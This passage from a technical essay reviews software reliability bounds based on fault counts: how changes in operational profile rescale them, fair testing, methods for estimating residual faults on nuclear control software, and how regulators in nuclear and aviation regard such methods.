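Fuzzing, which runs programs on machine-generated inputs to make them crash, provides data on a far larger scale. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and found that each additional vulnerability took exponentially more testing. If the number of faults found grows with the logarithm of T, the rate of finding new ones is proportional to 1/T, as are N/(eT) and the log-normal bound. However, one of the fuzzers stops at a program's first crash, and the vulnerability counts come from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, so the spread in failure rates is largely between programs. The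 fuzzers also steer towards code they have not yet reached, so their operational profile is not stable.

None of this settles the shape of the distribution of fault failure rates. A σ of about 2.5 looks defensible for large programs with deep branching, and assuming it tightens the bound by a little more than a factor of two, but a change in how people use the program can raise the failure rate by a much larger factor.

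### When the program's use changes

PREPRO's σ hardly differed between the two profiles, although the execution rates of individual blocks changed by up to a factor of ten. Even when σ is stable, a change of profile can make the software less reliable. Testing removes the faults that often cause failures under the test profile, but some of the remaining faults may cause failures often under the new one.

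In his 2002 paper on rescaling, Bishop calculates the effect from how often each segment of code runs. He assumes that each fault lies in one segment and is equally likely to be in any line, and that its failure rate rises and falls in proportion to the segment's execution rate. If segment j has L_j of the program's L lines, and its execution rate per test changes from q_j to q′_j, the limit on a fault in that segment changes by the factor q′_j/q_j. Averaging over all the places where the fault might be gives the scale factor

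S = Σ (L_j/L) · (q′_j/q_j),

and the bound immediately after the change becomes S·N/(eT).

In a simple example, a program has three segments of ten lines each: a root that always runs, and two branches. Testers send 99% of executions down one branch and 1% down the other, but users split them equally. The ratios of new to old execution rates are 1 for the root, 0.505 for the heavily tested branch and 50 for the lightly tested one. Their average, S, is 17.2, so the bound rises by that factor. If the two profiles are swapped, the ratios are 1, 1.98 and 0.02, and S is exactly 1, so the bound does not change.

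S is an average over possible fault locations. If the program has only one fault, that fault has a one-in-three chance of being in the neglected branch, where its limit rises fifty-fold.

The increase is temporary if maintainers go on correcting faults. The program enters its new use with at most N faults, so the ordinary bound, with time counted from the change, is N/(eT′) after a time T′. This drops below the rescaled bound once T′ exceeds T/S. After 10,000 tests of the three-segment program, the rescaled bound is lower for only about the first 580 executions in the new use. Those executions may matter most if a failure could kill someone.

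Bishop tried the method on the reactor-trip program from the PODS experiment, running 10,000 cycles under each of three input distributions. One was uniform, one favoured central values, and one favoured the extremes. The table gives S for each combination.

| Inputs in testing | Uniform in use | Extremes in use | Central values in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Mostly extremes | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
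| Mostly central values | 115 | 346 | 1.00 |

Much of a trip program's logic checks whether readings have gone out of range. Tests on central values seldom reach that code, and they missed six of the 140 segments that could run. For a segment that never ran in T tests, Bishop substitutes an execution rate of 1/(eT). He prints this as 0.00037 for 10,000 tests, but the correct value is 0.000037. If he calculated with the printed figure, the factors of 115 and 346 are too low by a factor of up to ten.

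He then used the measured failure rates of the program's 12 known faults to calculate the effect of changing the input profile after testing. A fault with rate λ in testing and λ′ in use contributes λ′·exp(−λT) to the failure rate after T tests. When the inputs changed from central to uniform, the failure rate rose steeply but stayed below the rescaled bound. It also stayed below the bound for the opposite change, and for PREPRO's 28 faults, where S was 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other. Because λ and λ′ are separate measurements, this is a test of the theory, though a small one, unlike his calculation with no change of profile.

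The weakest assumption is that failure rate follows execution rate. A segment may run just as often as before but receive more of the values that make it fail. Recent data show how sensitive programs can be to the pattern of their inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write many versions of a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile, and tested each version on a million random cases. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (Shape of Code, 2026) reran the tests on a few of these programs, changing only the distribution of the points within the same range.

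Clustering the points raised the failure rate across three programs by a factor of 1.9 to 3.9, whereas drawing new random points from the original distribution changed the number of failures by 10–20%. One Python program failed less often when the distribution changed. The post does not report how often each segment ran, so it is unclear whether S would have predicted the increase. Nobody had removed the faults found in the original tests, and removing them could make the relative change larger.

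### Fair testing

In the three-segment program, equal testing of equal branches left the bound unchanged however people later used the program. This is an example of what Bishop calls fair testing, in which the tester divides executions at each decision in proportion to the amount of code each branch controls. If one branch leads to 30 lines and the other to 140, they should receive 3/17 and 14/17 of the executions. Any later shift towards one branch then raises the limit on that branch's faults by as much as it lowers the limit on the other's, so S stays at 1.

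Few real programs allow this. A loop may run more times in use than it did in testing, and several parts of a program may call the same subroutine, so changing the balance in one part changes it elsewhere. Decisions also depend on one another. If one branch requires a variable to exceed 10 in half of the tests and a later one requires it to exceed 20 in 90%, no set of tests can satisfy both.

An engineer can still calculate how far a test profile is from fair. Bishop calculates an upper limit on S for any future use by assuming that every segment runs at its maximum possible rate at once. For the trip program, the limit is 6.6 after uniform testing, 1,059 after testing on central values, and 5.0 after testing with a mild bias towards extreme inputs.

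Bishop did not recommend replacing realistic tests with fair ones, citing practical obstacles and the lack of any evaluation of the theory's assumptions on realistic programs. Another reason to agree with him is that a fair profile keeps the bound from rising when the use changes, but gives no direct evidence of how the program behaves in the use its owners expect. He suggested using the theory to improve realistic testing by adding tests for the least-used code, counting the tests that developers run on separate modules, and monitoring which segments run in service.

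### Unequal profiles without a fault count

Rescaling N/(eT) still requires an estimate of N. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, remove that requirement for systems that have passed all their tests. They divide demands into classes, such as the different plant incidents that should trip a reactor. The system has passed n_i tests from class i, which makes up a proportion p_i of real demands and has an unknown pfd q_i. The probability of passing every test is then at most exp(−Σ n_i·q_i). For 95% confidence, they keep only combinations of pfds for which this bound is at least 0.05, so Σ n_i·q_i is at most ln(20), or about 3.

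The system's overall pfd is Σ p_i·q_i. It is highest when all the unreliability lies in the class with the most real demands per test, which gives a 95% upper limit of

ln(20) · max(p_i/n_i).

When the tests match real use, this limit reduces to the usual ln(20)/n for n tests in total. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of real demands to its share of the tests.

In their example, 3,000 tests across five classes support a pfd limit of 0.001, but only six of those tests cover one rare class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the limit rises 51-fold, to 0.051. An exact numerical solution gives 0.040, while an older formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.002. Adding 300 tests of the rare class beforehand would have kept the limit to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class would have kept it at 0.001 for any error of up to ten percentage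 points in a class's share of demands.

Bishop and Povyakalo show that the same formula works for code segments, using executions per run in place of p_i. It gives higher limits for the three-segment program than the 2002 method does. After 99:1 testing and equal use, the limit rises by a factor of 50, compared with 17.2 for S. After equal testing and 99:1 use, it rises by a factor of 1.98, although that testing is perfectly fair under Bishop's earlier theory. The 2002 method can average over the segments because it assumes that faults are equally likely in every line of code. Without that assumption, the fault could be in the segment whose use has grown most, and no test profile is fair to every future use.

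## Estimating the number of faults, and use in safety-critical industries

The bound N/(eT) is proportional to N, so underestimating N by a factor of three makes the bound three times too low. This is often tolerable, because Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, put the bound's pessimism at a factor of 3 to 10 in many cases. The guarantee for programs that probably have no faults leaves little room for error in N. If N is really 0.3 and an engineer estimates it as 0.1, the claimed chance of never failing is 90% when it may be only 70%.

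Adelard's researchers developed two ways to estimate N. One is based on a company's record of making and finding mistakes, and the other on how much of a program the tests have exercised.

### The barrier model

Bloomfield and Guerra treat software development as a series of stages that add faults, with checks that each remove a share of them. The share depends on the kind of fault. Module testing finds many coding mistakes, for example, but seldom reveals that a requirement was wrong from the start. If stage i adds R_i faults per thousand lines, and check j finds a fraction D_ij of those that reach it, the number left per thousand lines is

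N = Σ R_i · Π (1 − D_ij),

where the product covers every check that a fault from stage i has to pass. Here is an example with invented figures.

| Source of faults | Added per 1,000 lines | Found by requirements review | Found by design review | Found by code review | Found by testing | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Design | 5 | – | 60% | 25% | 60% | 0.6 |
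| Code | 20 | – | – | 70% | 90% | 0.6 |

Of the 30 faults added per 1,000 lines, 2.4 remain, so N would be 4.8 for a 2,000-line program. Requirements faults make up a sixth of the faults added but half of those that remain. Bloomfield and Guerra expected requirements faults to dominate the remaining faults at the company they studied too, because its checks were about ten times less effective against them than against other faults.

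If testing found only 80% of the coding faults instead of 90%, the number left would rise by a quarter, to 3.0, but the total found would fall by just 2%, from 27.6 to 27.0. Bloomfield and Guerra saw the same pattern in their own model. Correctly forecasting the number of faults found during development is therefore weak evidence that the forecast of N is right.

In practice nobody knows the rates exactly, so they used probability distributions instead. This gives a distribution for N, from which an engineer can take the average or a value that N is, say, 99% likely to be below.

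### A trial on two projects

A supplier of safety-critical systems gave Bloomfield and Guerra access to two projects. Project A was a new program of about 1,500 lines with unusually full records. Bloomfield and Guerra worked out from document dates and talks with the developers that the team had gone through the whole development process twice, because the client changed the requirements and about 70% of the code had to change. Most of the recorded modifications were made to meet changed requirements or improve documents. Bloomfield and Guerra counted only corrections of errors as faults.

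They estimated each check's efficiency by dividing the number of faults it found by the total found then and later. This gives an upper limit because the total leaves out undiscovered faults, so they adjusted it using the model's forecast of how many remained. The limits for Project A's code and design reviews were only 29–32%, compared with 40–90% in published industry data.

Seven versions of the model, with different rates and structures, gave averages of 0.95 to 2.69 residual faults per thousand lines of code. Bloomfield and Guerra concluded that later phases would very probably reveal between two and seven faults in Project A. They had no field data to check this estimate against.

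Project B, the third package of a larger system, did have field data. It had 12,500 lines of code, about 2,500 of them new. The model based on Project A gave a 50% chance of two to seven residual faults, with a middle value of about four, and five were found in the field.

This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison with a wide range, and five is only the number of faults found so far. Project B's earlier fault counts were also outside the model's range, although the model came close on the final count. The project's developers had recorded 0.48 faults per hundred lines before release. Bloomfield and Guerra describe the project's data as just within the model's 5% limit, but the limit they print for the total is 0.91.

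They also report that generic industry data can predict residual faults to within a factor of two or three. That figure comes from comparing the generic model with models calibrated on the company's own records. The comparison doesn't include the faults that users later found, so it is evidence that the models agree more than that they are accurate.

Bloomfield and Guerra warn that "a conservative model does not necessarily give conservative results", and that each use needs its own justification. Developers may make more mistakes, and reviewers may miss more of them, when a problem is novel or a project is under stress. A model that treats the rates of making and missing mistakes as independent then understates the chance that N, the number of faults, is large. A takeover or a change in safety culture could also make past projects a poor guide to the next one.

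They also consider what they call the iceberg effect, in which a program has many faults that fail too rarely for anyone to have counted them. Data on a large operating system had shown this pattern, but they thought it unlikely in the supplier's small products, which had been in use for many years. Missing such faults causes little error in the bound until T approaches the reciprocal of their failure rates, but the theory was originally meant for predictions over such long periods.

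### Counting what the tests have not reached

The coverage method assumes that faults are equally likely to be anywhere in a program, so the untested part contains a proportional share of them. *MC/DC based estimation and detection of residual faults in PLC logic networks* (Bishop, 2003) describes the relationship between code covered and faults found as nearly linear. If tests have missed a tenth of the code, about a tenth of the faults should remain.

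The relationship isn't exactly linear, because a test can run faulty code without triggering the fault, and some faults can show themselves in several places. Suppose each part of the program is equally likely to run in a test, at a rate a, so the untested fraction after T tests is U = exp(−aT). A fault that affects K parts, and causes a failure with probability f whenever one of them runs, has a failure rate of afK. It survives the tests with probability exp(−afKT), which equals U^(fK). Writing F for fK, and N₀ for the number of faults before testing, gives

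N = N₀ · U^F.

*Estimating PLC logic program reliability* (Bishop, 2004) applied this formula to a real control and protection system, which moves a mechanical device using motors and position sensors. A supplier had rebuilt the system's logic on a programmable logic controller, a type of industrial computer. The program was a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with 36 inputs and ten outputs, so trying every combination of inputs would take about 69 billion tests.

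The customer's tests found six faults. Bishop measured coverage by counting input–output pairs, which are combinations of values for which switching one input changes a particular output. About 220,000 of the customer's tests covered 195 of the 236 pairs, so U is 0.174. With F = 1.8, the formula leaves 4.2% of the six faults, so N is 0.26. The program then has at least a 74% chance of containing no faults and never failing, by the fractional-fault argument of 2002.

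That figure is very sensitive to F. With F = 1.5, N is 0.44 and the guarantee drops to 56%. With F = 1, N is about 1 and there is no guarantee. Bishop chose 1.8 because it fitted the discovery of the six faults better at high coverage. He had also compared several measures of coverage and kept the one that matched those faults best. He then used the same six faults as N₀, so N₀, F and the choice of measure all come from six faults in one program. N₀ should also be the number of faults present rather than the number found, but correcting this raises N only slightly, to 0.27 for F = 1.8 and 1.26 for F = 1.

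One of the rejected measures, coverage of the possible output values, reached 100% before the tests had revealed every fault, so the formula would have given an N of zero while faults remained. Bishop says that a linear relationship is probably the conservative assumption, and an assessor who adopts it cannot use the 74% figure.

### Predictions for the control logic

Bishop compared three forecasts of the program's chance of surviving another 100,000 demands. The worst-case bound with N = 6 and T = 220,000 gives 41%. Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian formula gives at most 69%, which is generous because it counts all 220,000 tests as free of failures. The estimate of 0.26 residual faults gives 74%, with no credit for past testing. The fault-based forecast is therefore higher than the Bayesian one only when Bishop uses 0.26, the less secure of his two values for N.

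He found support for the 74% in the program's later record: it passed more than a million further tests after the supplier corrected the six faults. But this record is strong evidence even without a fault count. If those tests resemble real demands, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 91% chance of completing the next 100,000 demands without failure, and the chance stays above 74% for about 350,000 demands. The fault-count guarantee is better over longer periods and when the program's use may change, since a program without faults is safe under any operational profile.

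The same program provided a harder test of Bishop's rescaling theory than his 2002 examples had. He measured how often each of the six faults caused a failure under two kinds of random test. In one, every input was equally likely to be on or off. In the other, he set the input probabilities so that the outputs changed often. The second kind found all six faults within 486 tests, while the first found only four after 10,000.

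Bishop then calculated what would happen if testers used the first kind and the operational inputs resembled the second. The average scale factor, S, was 1,893. At worst, the program's expected probability of failure would have been about twice the bound multiplied by this factor. He suggests that the faults were concentrated where use had grown most.

A more pessimistic factor of 3,775, which averages only the six largest increases, held in his plot, but only just. The failure probabilities he prints, which are rounded to one or two figures, would put the program up to 6% above even this bound between about 17,000 and 47,000 tests. In the opposite direction, he predicted a factor of no more than 1.3, and the probability of failure fell a hundredfold. In this case, testing that exercised the logic evenly protected against a change of use, but the average scale factor was not a safe allowance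 for one.

### Funding and uptake

The British nuclear industry paid for both studies. Bloomfield and Guerra worked under a nuclear safety research programme of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, and the same contract with British Energy funded Bishop's control-logic study. The theory's developers and their colleagues ran both studies as trials, and neither was part of an operator's case for running a plant.

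The HSE also commissioned Adelard to study "software of uncertain pedigree", such as commercial operating systems and program libraries whose development a safety engineer cannot inspect. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome summarise their 2001 report in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*. They use the bound to explain why small, stable products with many users and good fault reporting should become reliable, and suggest using it to estimate reliability from a product's size and period of use. The estimate would be one item in an evidence profile, alongside test results, analysis and field experience.

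Bishop and Bloomfield also extend the bound to upgrades. New functions bring new faults that have had little time to be found, and these can dominate the failure rate. A program that began with ten faults and has run for 10,000 hours has a mean time to failure of at least 2,718 hours. If an upgrade adds two faults, then after another 100 hours the lower bound on mean time to failure from those two alone is only 136 hours. A product that keeps gaining functions may never become more reliable overall.

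Their worked example is the safety case for DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises on preventing dust explosions. The requirement was that fewer than one in 100 consultations would give a dangerous result. The argument relies on statistical tests, checks of the code, field data on the underlying software and safeguards in the design, and does not use the N/(eT) bound.

Later nuclear work took a similar approach. *Justification of Smart Sensors for Nuclear Applications* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2005) cites methods that include static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022) describes how British operators justify instruments that contain software. They assess the manufacturer's development process with a questionnaire called Emphasis, then add independent tests and analyses. In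 the Swedish plant practice it describes, operating experience matters most. Neither account includes an estimate of residual faults.

The clearest uptake outside Adelard is in the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, which presents the bound as a way to use fault data. Pai's *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2002) gives the bound its own section. He calls the theory novel and its bounds pessimistic, and warns that they fail if more faults appear than the engineer estimated. He did not test the theory, and in his short version of the survival bound he mistakes the chance of failure over a short period for the chance of survival.

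No published safety case appears to rely on N/(eT). Many safety cases are confidential, and some of those may use the bound, but the public record consists of trials, guidance and citations.

### What regulators ask for

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a review of how risk models should treat software, with workshops in 2022 for industry and ONR inspectors. The review's main text does not mention the bound. It says that there is no accepted way to derive a best estimate of software reliability, and that no method it considered had input data that much of the technical community would find credible. The same objection would apply to an estimate of N based on a company's past projects, or on six faults in one program.

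The bound is also not well suited to what the review says is needed. Most failure rates in a nuclear risk model are best estimates. Deliberately pessimistic figures for software make software appear to dominate the risk and hide other weaknesses, so the reviewers wanted less pessimism. Under British guidance, the separate argument that a system meets its safety requirements should have 95–99% confidence, but N/(eT) is a limit on an average and has no confidence level.

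Aviation is more restrictive. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, mentions methods that predict reliability from development data such as the rate of finding defects. According to the passage quoted in ONR's review, the standard gives no guidance on them because the available methods "do not provide an adequate level of confidence". These methods include the barrier model's approach, although the quoted passage doesn't name it.

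### Bishop's argument from repair

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, kept the fault count but replaced the limit on failure rate with a limit on the total number of failures. If each failure leads to a successful correction with probability p_fix, a fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone, however large the fleet. If a failure causes an accident with probability p_acc, then N faults cause at most

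N · p_acc/p_fix

accidents on average over the fleet's lifetime.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula, so it still holds if the operational profile changes. The formula assumes that the fleet stops operating while maintainers work on a correction. Bishop's example is an avionics unit with one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of a correction after each failure and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a failure causes an accident. The expected totals are ten failures and 0.01 accidents.

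If the fleet keeps flying during the three months each correction takes, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles, to 0.021. Bishop assumes that the initial failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour and that the fleet grows by ten units a month for five years, with each unit in use 60% of the time. He calculates an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. But his formula for the fleet's flying time gives 7.9 million hours, half the figure he used, so the average should be 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. This is still far below the 10⁻⁷ he obtains without repair.

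The result depends directly on N, which Bishop sets to one, assuming thorough testing and analysis. He suggests that engineers could estimate N from experience with similar systems, for instance by studying FAA safety directives, and says that the parameters need more research.

He acknowledges that standards bodies and regulators did not accept this kind of argument. One reason is that it averages risk over the life of the fleet, while the people who fly first may face a much higher risk than those who fly after the corrections. He thought it might be more acceptable as a second line of argument, in case a claim that the critical code has no faults proved wrong. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion of the safety standard IEC 61508, he was still recommending it to engineers as a way to argue for a system whose software cannot be shown to meet a very low failure rate.
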